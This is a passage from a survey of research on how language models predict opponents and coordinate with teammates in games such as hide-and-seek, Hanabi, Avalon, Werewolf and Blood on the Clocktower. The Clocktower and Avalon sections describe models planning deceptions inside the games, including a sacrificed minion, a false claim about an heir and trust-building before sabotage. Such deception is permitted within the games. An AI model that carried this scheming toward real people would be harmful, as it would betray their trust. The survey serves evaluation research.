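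The model's reports about the opponent support this reading. A second version, trained to write out its prediction as well, also earned more in both roles. When asked how likely the opponent thought it was to make a given choice, it answered with a mean squared error of 0.016, worse than the 0.011 it would have scored by always answering 50%. Its error in forecasting the opponent's next move fell from 0.168 to 0.131, still far worse than the 0.052 for a constant 50%. These figures come from only six recorded matches of ten rounds each.

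### Forecasts when the opponent's type is unknown

In live play, a model's choices affect what the opponent does next, so two models soon face different situations. Xie and colleagues therefore also had models forecast moves in recorded matches, where every model sees the same history.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B directly on the programs' move probabilities. When the prompt described the opponent's type and settings, training reduced the model's error on 60 new matches from 0.081 to 0.010. Always predicting 50% gave an error of 0.059. On another 60 matches, the trained model's error was 0.012 with that description and 0.052 without it. The model had learned to use the description to predict the opponent's moves, but not to work out which opponent it faced from the moves alone.

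Leaving the description out of half the training examples reduced the error on histories without a description to 0.034, compared with 0.049 for a version given the same amount of extra training with the description in every example. Forecasts improved for opponents of depth 1 and 2 but got worse for depth 0. For depth 2, they were still not reliably better than a constant forecast of 50%.

A version of the model trained by reinforcement learning responded correctly to its own predictions, but those predictions were bad. Its stated prediction, best reply and final move agreed with one another at least 99% of the time. However, its predictions had an error of 0.117, compared with 0.078 for always predicting 50%, and it lost about 4 points per match.

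### Supplying the opponent's belief

Xie and colleagues used GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, to find out which step in the chain is difficult. When given the exact rules by which the opponent updates its beliefs, GPT-5.4 calculated the probability of the opponent's next move to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 cases, so it could do the arithmetic.

GPT-5.4 did much worse without the rules or the opponent's type. Over 24 ten-round matches, its reports of what the opponent believed had an error of 0.027, while always answering 50% would have had an error of 0.013. Asking for these reports did not clearly improve its forecasts of the opponent's moves, which had an error of 0.059 with the reports and 0.064 without them. A small predictor trained on other matches had an error of 0.019 using the same histories. The histories therefore contained useful evidence, although the predictor also had the advantage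 of training on how such opponents usually behave.

A constant guess of 50% was hard to beat because the opponents' beliefs were typically only about 11 percentage points away from it. GPT-5.4's reports did worse, typically missing by about 16 points, but they could still have been on the correct side of 50% often enough to be useful.

In the last experiment, GPT-5.4 made a forecast and a choice for 54 decisions from six matches, using either its own estimate of the opponent's belief or the true belief. It chose the best action in 36 cases (66.7%) with its own estimate and in 52 (96.3%) with the true belief, which also reduced its forecast error from 0.043 to 0.015. True beliefs also led to better choices than beliefs taken from other matches, so the benefit came from the correct information and not just from having a number in the prompt.

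A seeker that is told what the hider expects needs little reasoning to use that information, though. If the hider expects the seeker in the attic, it will probably choose the cellar, so the seeker should look there. The result shows that GPT-5.4 can make this inference reliably, and that its own estimates of what the hider expected were often not accurate enough to use.

The samples are small. The 54 decisions include only one match for each combination of role and opponent depth, and GPT-5.4 never had more than nine earlier rounds to learn from. It also reasoned before answering in these tests but not in live play, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. The live comparisons between open-weight models are even rougher, because they combine old and new runs with different prompts, software and length limits. One prompt wrongly asked the hider to predict its opponent's "hiding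 action". In some runs, the software replaced incomplete replies with random moves.

### Mistaken beliefs that confirm themselves

In live play, a player's moves determine what it can find out, which a recorded match doesn't capture. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026) studied this in a two-player prisoner's dilemma. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five fixed strategies. After every sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers asked it which strategy it was facing and what it would do, and recorded the probability it gave to each possible answer.

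The model usually settled on a belief about its opponent before it settled on a move. Its mistakes did the most harm against tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. The best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate. The model ended nearly half of these rounds with the wrong idea of its opponent, and in 94.6% of those cases it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in its reasoning.

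The game can make the mistake hard to correct. If the model keeps defecting, tit-for-tat does too, and eventually the ten rounds shown to the model contain only mutual defection. An opponent who always defects would produce the same record. One cooperative move would distinguish the two, because tit-for-tat would cooperate in the next round, but a player who is sure that the opponent always defects has no reason to cooperate.

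Against an opponent that moved at random, the model identified the strategy only 26% of the time but gave the best move an average probability of 87%. Defecting is the best move against a random player, and it is also what the model tended to do when uncertain.

### The inspection game and rock-paper-scissors

Stronger models have adapted well to programmed opponents in other games. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared models from August to October 2025 with people in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. In their inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee wants to work only when there is an inspection. The employer was a program that learned the employee's habits and accounted for how its own past choices had shaped the employee's expectations.

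Each player made 150 choices. Some models also played with a prompt that asked them to predict the employer's choice first.

| Player | Average payoff per round, ordinary prompt | Average payoff when asked to predict first | Accuracy of those predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 18.0 | 25.1 | At chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |
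| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| People | About 27 | Not tested | Not tested |

Sohail and colleagues attribute the gains to better reasoning about the opponent. That may be true of GPT-4.1, but Gemini and DeepSeek also earned more, even though their predictions were no better than guesses, so accurate prediction can't explain their gains. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek chose to work in only 1.4% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 4.8%, which made them easy to catch. Asking for a prediction led them to vary their choices, and this alone could have raised their payoffs. Across all groups, including people, those who switched more often also earned more.

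In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5, DeepSeek and 172 people played 40 rounds against an opponent at each reasoning depth. GPT-5 had the highest average score at every depth. Its score rose by 0.057 points for each extra step in the opponent's reasoning, while people's fell by 0.032 and DeepSeek's by 0.233. Asking DeepSeek to predict first halved its decline but didn't improve its overall score.

Sohail and colleagues then fitted mathematical models of reasoning to the choices. By this measure, GPT-5 responded at the right depth to all three opponents. DeepSeek did so fully against depth 0, partly against depth 1, and not against depth 2. People showed much the same pattern as DeepSeek. Such a fit describes the choices but can't establish how a language model arrived at them. The share of rounds in which players responded at the right depth also wasn't reliably related to their scores.

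The conditions favoured GPT-5, which reasoned before each move and could see the last ten rounds, while people had three seconds to choose and no written record. GPT-5 also never had to state a forecast. Its results are therefore compatible with GPT-5.4's poor forecasts in hide-and-seek, because a player can choose well without being able to state accurate probabilities.

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) adds to the evidence that leading models can exploit patterns. In 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 won more often than the 411 people who had played the same programs. The researchers also searched automatically for short programs that would reproduce each player's choices. The best simple program for Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a more detailed record of the opponent's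 behaviour than the best one for people. Because every opponent had a pattern that a player could exploit by keeping careful records, these results are evidence of skill at finding regularities more than of skill at inferring beliefs.

### Watching without playing

A model that only watches a game can't win by luck or through a habit that happens to suit the opponent. In *Observer, Not Player*, Wang and Liu (2025) had three models watch two programs play 200 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. After a ten-round warm-up, the models had to name both players' strategies from a list of 19. Random guessing would get both right about 0.3% of the time.

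| Players observed | o3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One favours rock, one always plays paper | 57.5% | 21.5% | 0% |
| Both mix moves in fixed proportions | 41.5% | 0% | 0% |
| One responds to the other's previous move | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0% |

In the first two match-ups, an observer can find the answer by counting moves. In its written explanations, o3 did this and compared the observed proportions with those on the list. All three models failed when a player responded to the previous round. Counting doesn't work in that case because the observer has to connect each move with what the other player did before it.

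The percentages are less precise than they look because each comes from successive guesses about a single match, so one early mistake could affect many rounds. Even an ideal observer would make errors, because some strategies on the list differ by only about eight percentage points in how often they use a move, and the models could look back at most 50 rounds. All three models are old by the standards of late 2026.

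### Recognising a belief without using it

Tests based on short stories have found almost the reverse of the hide-and-seek results. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses stories in which one person lacks an important piece of information. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model must say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, once told that she paid, whether paying was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. A later version of the study includes GPT-5.

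| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Scores far below 50% indicate a systematic error. The models judged Mary as if she knew what the reader knows, although they had correctly answered that she didn't. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. Prompting it to think step by step didn't help, because it reasoned about the snake's danger without considering what the neighbour could see.

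The first column probably overstates how well models recognise ignorance. The main character is always unaware, so a model that always answers "no" gets full marks. Llama 3.2 1B scored 91.8% on this question while the larger Llama 3.2 3B scored 62.1%, which suggests that some of the high scores may come from a tendency to say "no". Matching stories in which Mary does know about the mould would test this.

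In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B recognised what the characters knew in 99.4% of cases but correctly predicted their behaviour in only 28.9%. Reminding the model what the character knew raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%, and brief extra training on an answered example raised it to 69.7%.

Showing the model answered examples, without training it on them, also raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 66.0%, but its accuracy at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. The examples may have taught it which kind of answer was likely more than how to use a belief. Saxena and colleagues tested only models with 7 billion to 20 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. The gap also didn't appear on every test, as Qwen2.5-7B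 was better at reasoning about how mental states change over time than at identifying the states.

### How both patterns can hold

GPT-5.4 could use an opponent's belief but had trouble working it out, while models in the story tests worked out a character's belief and then ignored it. In the story tests, anyone who knows that crisp cans are opaque can tell that Mary is unaware of the mould, but nothing in the question about her behaviour draws attention to this. The hide-and-seek prompt did draw attention to the opponent's belief, but GPT-5.4 had to estimate that belief from a few partly random moves.

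Different remedies therefore helped the two models. GPT-5.4 improved when it received a correct belief in place of its own inaccurate one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already had the right belief in the story test, so it was enough for Gu and colleagues to repeat the model's own answer about what the character knew. This raised its accuracy in predicting behaviour from 67.0% to 96.9%.

Both problems can occur in the same game. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in repeated two-action games against opponents who chose each action with a fixed probability. They trained a simple statistical tool to estimate the opponent's strategy from the models' internal activity. These estimates were more accurate than the ones the models gave when asked, so some information was lost between the internal activity and the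 answer.

The models lost more when turning the estimate into a move. Playing the best reply to their internal estimate would have raised their payoff in about 95% of games, and they also made poor use of the beliefs they stated. The internal estimates may be little more than a tally of past moves, because a similar tool that saw only the move history did almost as well at estimating the opponent's strategy.

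Unlike Xie and colleagues, Sobotka and colleagues found that writing the estimate into the prompt didn't consistently improve play, though it did change the models' moves. The results may differ because turning a forecast into a good move was harder in the games that Sobotka and colleagues used. In hide-and-seek, a player with a forecast only has to match or avoid it. Their games had payoffs such as 4.2 and 8.9 points, and the prompt asked for only a single letter, so the model had to compare two expected payoffs without writing out any working.

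### What two-action games leave out

With only two hiding places, at least two of the opponents of depth 0, 1 and 2 will always make the same choice, as depths 1 and 2 do in the attic example. An evaluator therefore needs many rounds to find out which opponent a model is responding to. A simple reactive rule, such as switching places after two losses, may also produce the same moves as reasoning about the opponent's beliefs. Xie and colleagues recommend designing games in which the two approaches lead to different choices.

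The opponents are also simpler than people. Each program uses one method throughout a match, whereas a person may change approach partway through or follow no consistent method. A model that learns to predict these programs may have learned only the quirks of one family of algorithms.

Above all, hide-and-seek has one opponent, one belief to estimate and no conversation. That belief is the probability the program assigns to the model's next move, and the model can influence it only by moving. In the six-player game of Mafia described earlier, Ben had to judge whether Clara and Finn each believed Dev, and anything he said could have changed their minds.

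## Measuring how well teammates coordinate

The programs in the previous section played without allies. In Mafia or Avalon, a player also has to coordinate with teammates, which takes several abilities. Teammates who can talk in private may plan together, as when two werewolves agree on a victim and on the story each will tell in the morning. Players who can't talk have to work out what their partners will expect them to do. A player with an unfamiliar partner has to coordinate without the habits that regular partners develop.

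An agent can be good at one of these abilities and poor at another. Two werewolves may agree on a clever plan overnight and then contradict each other when a villager asks something they hadn't prepared for. Two agents that coordinate perfectly after a thousand games together may be unable to coordinate with anyone else. Most matches described so far can't separate these abilities, because one model usually plays every member of a team.

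### Why identical copies look coordinated

Suppose two models play friends who have lost each other in a town, and each must choose, without communicating, to wait at the library or the station. Copies of model A choose the library 90% of the time by default. Two copies will therefore meet with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, without either predicting what the other will do. Copies of model B choose the station 90% of the time, so they also meet 82% of the time. If A and B play together, they meet with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or only 18%. If A predicted B's preference and always went to the station, they would meet 90% of the time.

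The card game Hanabi poses a more complex version of the same problem. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each player can see everyone's cards except their own. Together they try to lay out cards in five colours, each from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On their turn, players can play a card, discard one, or use a hint to tell a partner which of the partner's cards have a certain colour or number. Hints are too scarce to describe every card, so regular players give them meanings beyond the literal one. One group may agree that a hint about a single card means "play it now", while another may take the same hint to mean "keep this, we'll need it later".

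Each convention works well when everybody shares it. But suppose a player from the second group gives a hint about a partner's red 5 when the red pile has only reached 2. A partner from the first group plays the card. Although both players followed their own group's convention correctly, the play counts as a mistake and wastes the only red 5 in the deck.

Programs that learn Hanabi only by playing with copies of themselves can develop private conventions of this kind. They may score close to the maximum with each other but badly with a program that someone else trained. An evaluator can detect this by replacing one of the partners with such a program.

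The LLM-Coordination Benchmark, which Agashe and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests language models on four purely cooperative games, including Hanabi, and on 198 multiple-choice questions about them. Models of the GPT-4 generation did well when the right move depended mainly on the state of the game, and worse when it depended on what a partner believed or intended. But playing with unfamiliar partners hurt their play less than it hurt that of programs trained by self-play. One likely reason is that language models learn from much the same human writing, so even models from different developers share many conventions from the start. If so, a team of different language models is an easier test of coordination than a team that includes people.

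### Choosing the same word without talking

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested silent coordination with a one-move game. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words in random order, and they win if they choose the same word. In one example, a tailor and a surgeon see "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". Both players learn from the prompt who knows whose profession, and the best choice depends on this.

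| Who knows what | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | Stitches | The word suits both of them |
| The tailor knows that the partner is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor | Scalpel | The surgeon can only go by its own profession, and the tailor can foresee this |
| Neither knows the other's profession | Bicycle | The word favours neither profession |

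The researchers tested 14 models on every combination of ten word sets, three states of knowledge and three prompts, for a total of 1,260 games. They used one prompt to ask for an immediate answer, another for step-by-step reasoning, and a third for reasoning about what the other player knew. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice in nearly every game where at least one player knew the other's profession.

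The other 13 models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and open-weight models of 1 billion to 31 billion parameters. When only one player knew the other's profession, these models typically matched on the expected word in about 20% to 30% of games. Two players choosing at random would do so in one game in 16, or about 6%. The informed player usually erred by choosing its own word or the shared one, failing to account for how little its partner knew. When neither player knew the other's profession, most models succeeded in 10% to 30% of games with the prompt about the other player's knowledge and almost always failed with the other two prompts. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble without that prompt about the other player's knowledge.

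Each model played only ten games for each combination of prompt and knowledge, so a score of 30% is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 60%. The pattern across 13 models is more reliable than any one model's score. Gemini was the only leading large model included, so the study can't show whether its main rivals would fail.

The expected answers are also open to question. A surgeon who knows nothing about its partner could notice "fabric" and "stitches" in the list and guess that the partner works with cloth. If both players then chose "stitches", they would win the game they had been told to play, but the study would count the match as accidental. Prompts that asked for reasoning tended to reduce unexpected matches but only sometimes increased expected ones.

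To find out why pairs failed, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the models' written reasoning. It noted the most advanced of four levels that each text reached:

1. The player relied on word associations or a random choice.
2. It considered what the partner would do.
3. It considered what the partner knew or thought.
4. It considered what the partner thought about the player's own knowledge or reasoning.

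Gemini also judged whether the reasoning was consistent with the prompt, for example whether a player claimed that its partner knew something that, according to the prompt, the partner didn't know. By these grades, weaker models often wrote about their partner's knowledge but got it wrong. In many failed games, however, the players tracked both sides' knowledge correctly and still didn't match.

Rocca and colleagues guided the grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with ten examples they had graded themselves, but they did not formally compare its other grades with human ones. Gemini also wrote the word lists and was the best player. The word it would pick to link a tailor and a surgeon when writing a list is probably the word it would pick in the game, and it may grade reasoning like its own as more coherent. Pairing it with a different strong model, on word lists that people wrote, would be a fairer test.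 The researchers plan to add mixed pairs and stricter checks of the lists.

### Clocktower Bench

Blood on the Clocktower tests private planning. The evil team has a Demon, who kills a player each night, and one or more minions who help. They know one another and can whisper during the day. The good players try to identify and execute the Demon. Patel had language models play 386 games for Clocktower Bench, published in November 2026. Copies of one model formed the good team and copies of another formed the evil team.

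Models have become much better at this game within a year. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, finished about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which corresponds to Astra winning about 92% of games between them. GPT-5.4, released in March, finished 580 points below Astra, according to Blanco's (2026) article about the benchmark, *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*.

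Patel credits better coordination between agents, along with better strategic reasoning and more consistent play over a long game. The ratings alone can't show whether coordination contributed, since eight good individual reasoners might win just as often. Blanco also reports that OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic comes from playing the good side, where OpenAI's models are more sceptical of isolated pieces of evidence. On the evil side, the two companies' models are almost equal. Only evil players can plan with partners they know to be loyal, so skill at judging testimony probably explains more of the gap between the companies than skill at private planning.

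### The sacrificed minion and the heir

The transcripts contain more direct evidence of coordination. In one game, GPT-6 Astra played the evil side against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon, Harper, claimed to be the Investigator, a good player who is told who might be evil. Alex, a minion, was the Baron, whose power works whether or not he is alive. Alex whispered to Harper that he was "expendable, especially if an Undertaker can see Baron and bolster Harper". The Undertaker is a good player who learns the role of anyone the village executes.

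Harper publicly accused Alex, and the village executed him. The real Undertaker then announced that Alex had been the Baron and concluded that Harper's information was real. The Demon became the most trusted player, killed the good players one by one, and won.

Alex predicted which player would check the accusation, what that player would find, and what the village would conclude about Harper. Everything the Undertaker reported was true, so the trick depended on what the others would infer from it.

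How much the village should have trusted Harper depends on how often evil players accuse their own teammates. Suppose the villagers thought Harper was equally likely to be a real Investigator or an evil player, and assume a real Investigator's accusation is always right. If evil players in this position accuse a real teammate 10% of the time, the Undertaker's report raises the chance that Harper is genuine to 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91%. If they do it half the time, the chance is only 67%. The good players therefore needed to estimate how their opponents behave, which they couldn't do by logic alone.

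In the other game, Opus 5.5 played the evil side against Opus 4.6. One good player, also called Harper, was the Saint, whose execution makes the good side lose immediately. The village had correctly identified the Demon, Jules, and was about to execute him. One of his minions could become the new Demon if he died, and she noted privately that the "town wouldn't have any way to know" this had happened.

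She therefore joined the attack on Jules, but argued that if his death did not end the game, the village should execute Harper the next day, because Harper's claim to be the Saint would be the only thing left unexplained. Harper, convinced that things would turn out well, called this a "fair deal". With his last words, Jules told the others to remember, when the game went on, that Harper was the liar. If the village kept to the bargain, it would execute the Saint and lose.

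The minion had to predict what the villagers would conclude from an event that had not yet happened. The game ends when an ordinary Demon dies, so if it continues, that suggests the village killed the wrong player. The villagers could have thought of another explanation, because everyone knows that the possible roles include one that inherits the Demon's place. Jules also had to recognise that his partner's attack was helping their team, and support it instead of defending himself.

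Both examples are stronger evidence than a win would be, because each minion described the expected effect in its private reasoning before it occurred. But experienced human players also use both tricks, and the models may have read about them. An evaluator could check for this by changing the rules slightly, for example by removing every role that can inspect an executed player. A minion who understands why the sacrifice works should then be less willing to offer it.

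### How often do such schemes work?

Patel chose these games because the play impressed him, so they show what the models can do, but not how often they do it or how often a similar scheme fails. He also writes that the games reveal limits in the models' long-term strategy and reasoning. According to Blanco, the benchmark's website has 538 games with every player's reasoning. An evaluator could use them to count how often a minion proposes its own sacrifice and how often the village then trusts the accuser, and to check whether the evil side wins those games more often than others.

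Clocktower Radio has published counts of this kind from 1,560 games between 27 models. The good side won 60% of the games. A minion took the Demon's place after an execution or other death 137 times, and villages executed the Saint in 71 games, or 4.6%. Traps that end with the Saint's execution therefore succeeded in at most 4.6% of games, and probably far fewer, because a village can also execute the Saint by ordinary mistake. These figures include games without a Saint, so the rate in games with one must be higher. The 27 models don't include GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5, which may use such schemes more often.

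The two Clocktower rankings also differ on models they share. On Clocktower Radio, GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting is rated 1681 ± 53 and Opus 4.6 1617 ± 70. In Clocktower Bench, GPT-5.4 is about 150 points below Opus 4.6. Chance may explain part of the difference, and so may the harness. Besides asking for the written role arrangements mentioned earlier, Clocktower Radio makes models compress their memory of the game into short notes, to imitate human forgetting. A model that needs less help with either task would lose part of its advantage there.

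Older models coordinated far less. In a few dozen informal Clocktower games between copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet or Claude 4 Opus, evil players knew who their teammates were but made little use of it. The Demon learns three good roles that nobody holds and that are therefore safe to impersonate, but Demons did not share these with their minions. They did when the prompt included this advice, but evil players still did not share other useful information. For example, the Spy, a minion who can see every player's role, did not tell its teammates what it saw.

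Players on the good team often agreed with one another for bad reasons. In one game, a player the others had good reason to trust invented a rule about the Investigator. Three teammates repeated it as fact and based their votes on it. The player they voted against happened to be the Demon, so the result and the unanimous vote both looked like good teamwork.

### Reputations in repeated Avalon

*Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) studied how strangers can learn whom to trust by playing together repeatedly, using 188 games of Avalon with GPT-5.1 in every seat. After each game, the players learned everyone's role and wrote notes on their own play and everyone else's. In most games, they carried these notes into the next one.

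In the main series, the same five players played 50 games under fixed names. They cited past games 105 times in their discussions, for example to recommend a pair who usually played straightforwardly at the start. Ellawela counted praise such as "trustworthy" in the notes from the first 20 games. The two most praised players, Alice and Diana, received 150 places on approved missions in the following games, compared with 103 for the two least praised. The difference was still 38% after Ellawela left out the places that leaders gave themselves.

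But all five players were copies of GPT-5.1 with the same instructions. They differed only in their names, memories, speaking positions and roles, so Alice was no more trustworthy by nature than the others. The praise may mostly reflect which roles the players happened to be dealt. Players called Bob "straightforward" in 27 notes after games in which he had been good and in none after games in which he had been evil. A player who was good more often in the first 20 games would therefore receive more praise, and one who was good more often in the later games would tend to be picked for more teams, since Merlin can steer teams away from evil players. To separate the effect of reputation from luck, an evaluator could swap the names in the players' notes before a new game and see whether the team invitations change accordingly.

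Some players pointed out this danger. In game 35, Bob warned that relying on past games "can be a trap" if a trusted player has drawn an evil role this time.

Memory may have helped the good side somewhat, though the difference could be chance. In games with five to ten players, the evil side won 40 of 60 with memory and 48 of 60 matching games without it.

Ellawela also varied how long GPT-5.1 reasoned before acting. Evil players let early missions succeed, to build trust before a later sabotage, in 9 of 12 games at medium or high effort and in 27 of 76 five-player games at low effort. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although there were only 12 games at the higher efforts and they came from a separate series. In that series, evil players used the tactic in five of six games at medium effort and four of six at high effort, so there is no sign that high effort made it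 more common than medium effort did.

This patience involves some silent teamwork, because evil players in these games could confer privately only at the end, before guessing who Merlin was. If both evil players are on the same mission, one sabotage is enough to make it fail, and a second exposes them both. Counting these double sabotages would show how well they anticipate each other, but the study doesn't report the number.

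### Dividing work in Minecraft

In some games, teammates mostly need to stay out of each other's way. *PillagerBench* (Schipper, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had teams of two compete in two-minute matches in the building game Minecraft. In one contest, a team scores by harvesting mushrooms, which grow back only if someone keeps clearing away slime blocks, so it makes sense for one player to harvest while the other clears. In the other, teams grow ingredients, cook, and may submit only three kinds of food, so the best choice depends on what the opponents are taking or destroying.

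The researchers built an agent called TactiCrafter, in which one call to a language model writes a shared plan of up to six lines for both players. Another part keeps notes on cause and effect in the game, and a third summarises the opponents' tactics. In each contest, TactiCrafter faced four scripted teams and one that did nothing.

| Team | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 15% |
| GPT-4o with one simple prompt | 42% |
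| TactiCrafter with o3-mini | 36% |
| TactiCrafter with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% |
| TactiCrafter with GPT-4o | 46% |
| TactiCrafter with GPT-4o, without the opponent summary | 45% |

Each row should represent about 150 contests, so the gap between 46% and 42% is only six wins and could easily be luck. Removing the opponent summary lowered the win rate by one percentage point. The summary also required less inference than its name suggests, because the game announced many of the players' actions in a chat both teams could read.

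TactiCrafter seemed to adapt to particular opponents. After five rounds against one scripted team, it won 47% of sixth rounds against the same team and 38% against a different one. The whole difference came from the cooking contest, where it won 60% against the same team and 44% against a different one. In the mushroom contest, it won 33% against either. Schipper and colleagues also had TactiCrafter practise against a copy of itself. Its average margin against the scripted teams improved from −8 to −1.8 points in the mushroom contest after 15 rounds, but fell from 3 to −5.2 points in the cooking contest after 20. They attribute the fall to overspecialisation, saying the players had adapted to one opponent in a contest where the opponent matters a great deal.

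All these models are old by late-2026 standards. The design also leaves teamwork largely untested, because both players receive the same plan from a common source. To test it, the researchers could give each player its own planner or replace one player with a different agent.

### Measures that separate coordination from skill

The simplest measure of teamwork is how often teammates vote for the same player, which AmongUs-X's consensus score captures in a similar form. But players may agree only because they have seen the same evidence. Suppose each villager independently votes for Red 60% of the time and for each of two other suspects 20% of the time. Any two villagers will agree with probability 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2², or 44%, without coordinating at all. An evaluator can correct for this with

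(*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*),

where *A* is the observed agreement and *E* is the agreement expected from independent votes. If villagers actually agree 70% of the time, the corrected value is (0.70 − 0.44)/(1 − 0.44), or 0.46. This removes agreement that comes from each player's overall tendencies, but evidence that turns up in only some games can still raise it.

High agreement isn't always desirable either, because an evil team that always votes together is easy to spot. In the Mafia game described earlier, Ben voted against his partner Ana to protect himself, and Alex asked Harper to accuse him. A more informative measure for evil players compares their votes with the ones that would have given their team the best chance of winning.

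Teammates are less likely to corroborate each other's claims by accident. If one impostor in Among Us falsely claims to have been in the storage room, an evaluator can check whether the other impostor supports the story, and how often crewmates support the same kind of claim. This would test Mirakhor's suggestion that pairs of impostors won so often in AmongUs-X because they covered for each other. The evaluator should also ask the listeners whether they believed the story, because too much mutual support can expose a pair, as it did with Grok 4's werewolves in Foaster's benchmark.

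Replacing a partner shows how much a team depends on shared habits. Let *S*(A, A) be the average score of two copies of model A, and *S*(A, B) the score of a mixed pair. The loss from mixing is

[*S*(A, A) + *S*(B, B)] / 2 − *S*(A, B).

Suppose two copies of model A average 20 points in Hanabi and two copies of model B average 16. If a mixed pair scores 18, the average of the two, the loss is zero, and B may just be the weaker player. If the pair scores 11, the loss is 7 points, and the two models probably interpret hints differently. The evaluator can then let the pair play more games with a record of the earlier ones. A model that can learn a partner's conventions should recover some of the loss. In some games, a team can lose through illegal moves, as often happened with Codenames in the MindGames competition. The evaluator has to count formatting errors separately in these games, or a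 partner that breaks the rules will look like one that misunderstands.

An evaluator can measure how much private planning helps a team by running the same games with and without the private channel. In Clocktower, evil players would still know one another but could no longer whisper, and the fall in their win rate would show how much whispering had helped. The win rate might fall very little for a team of identical copies, since each can guess what the others would have proposed, so the comparison should also include mixed teams.

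An evaluator needs nearly 400 games with whispers and as many without to reliably detect a fall from 55% to 45%. Patel spent about $20,000 on Clocktower Bench, or roughly $40 to $50 a game. At that rate, the comparison would cost between $30,000 and $40,000 for a single pair of models.

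## Telling opponent modelling from reliance on surface cues

A villager in Werewolf may vote to exile a hesitant player because hesitant players often turn out to be werewolves. Hesitation is a surface cue, an observable feature that can guide a good move without any reasoning about another player's aims. Another villager may cast the same vote after considering what each player stands to gain and concluding that only a werewolf would dodge a particular question. An evaluator cannot tell from the vote, or from a win that follows, whether the villager reasoned about other players' aims or relied on a surface cue.

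Asking players for probabilities doesn't show whether they are modelling their opponents or relying on surface cues. If werewolves hesitate more than villagers, a player who watches only for hesitation can state well-calibrated suspicions and do well on the detection measures described earlier.

Mittal (2026), in *Triadic Werewolf*, calls this the cue-sufficiency problem and changes the game so that opponent modelling and reliance on surface cues lead to different votes. The new version adds a Jester, who wins only if the others vote to exile the Jester, in which case everyone else loses. The Jester therefore tries to look like a werewolf.

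### How a Jester changes the meaning of suspicion

Suppose one player looks far more suspicious than the rest. The right vote depends on who that player is and who is voting.

| The suspicious player is | Simple rule: exile the top suspect | Best vote for a villager | Best vote for a werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| A werewolf | Exile | Exile | Usually against exile, to save a partner |
| A wrongly suspected villager | Exile | Against exile | Exile |
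| The Jester | Exile | Against exile | Against exile |

Without a Jester, only the first two rows are possible. A villager doesn't know which one applies, but suspicion makes the first more likely, so the simple rule and careful reasoning usually give the same answer.

To see what the third row changes, suppose nine players are alive: two werewolves, the Jester and six players on the village side. Werewolves and the Jester look suspicious 80% of the time, and everyone else 20% of the time. From a villager's point of view, a suspicious-looking player has a 47% chance of being a werewolf, a 24% chance of being the Jester and a 29% chance of being innocent. Voting for that player is risky but may still be the best choice.

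A werewolf already knows who her partner is. Any other player who looks suspicious has a 40% chance of being the Jester, compared with 4% for one who doesn't. Voting for whoever looks suspicious is therefore much worse for her than for a villager, so her votes are a better test of whether an agent is modelling its opponents or relying on surface cues.

### Sixty games with a Jester

Mittal's games had six Villagers, a Doctor, two Werewolves and a Jester. There was no Seer, whose checks on other players would have given the village more reliable evidence than suspicion. Players debated, voted and gave their reasons, heard the suspects' defence, and voted again. Exiling a player required votes from a majority of the living players.

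In each game, one model played every role. The three models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, date from December 2024 to August 2025. In half the games, the Jester could read lessons that the same model had written after earlier games.

| Model | Jester's lessons | Villagers' wins | Werewolves' wins | Jester's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
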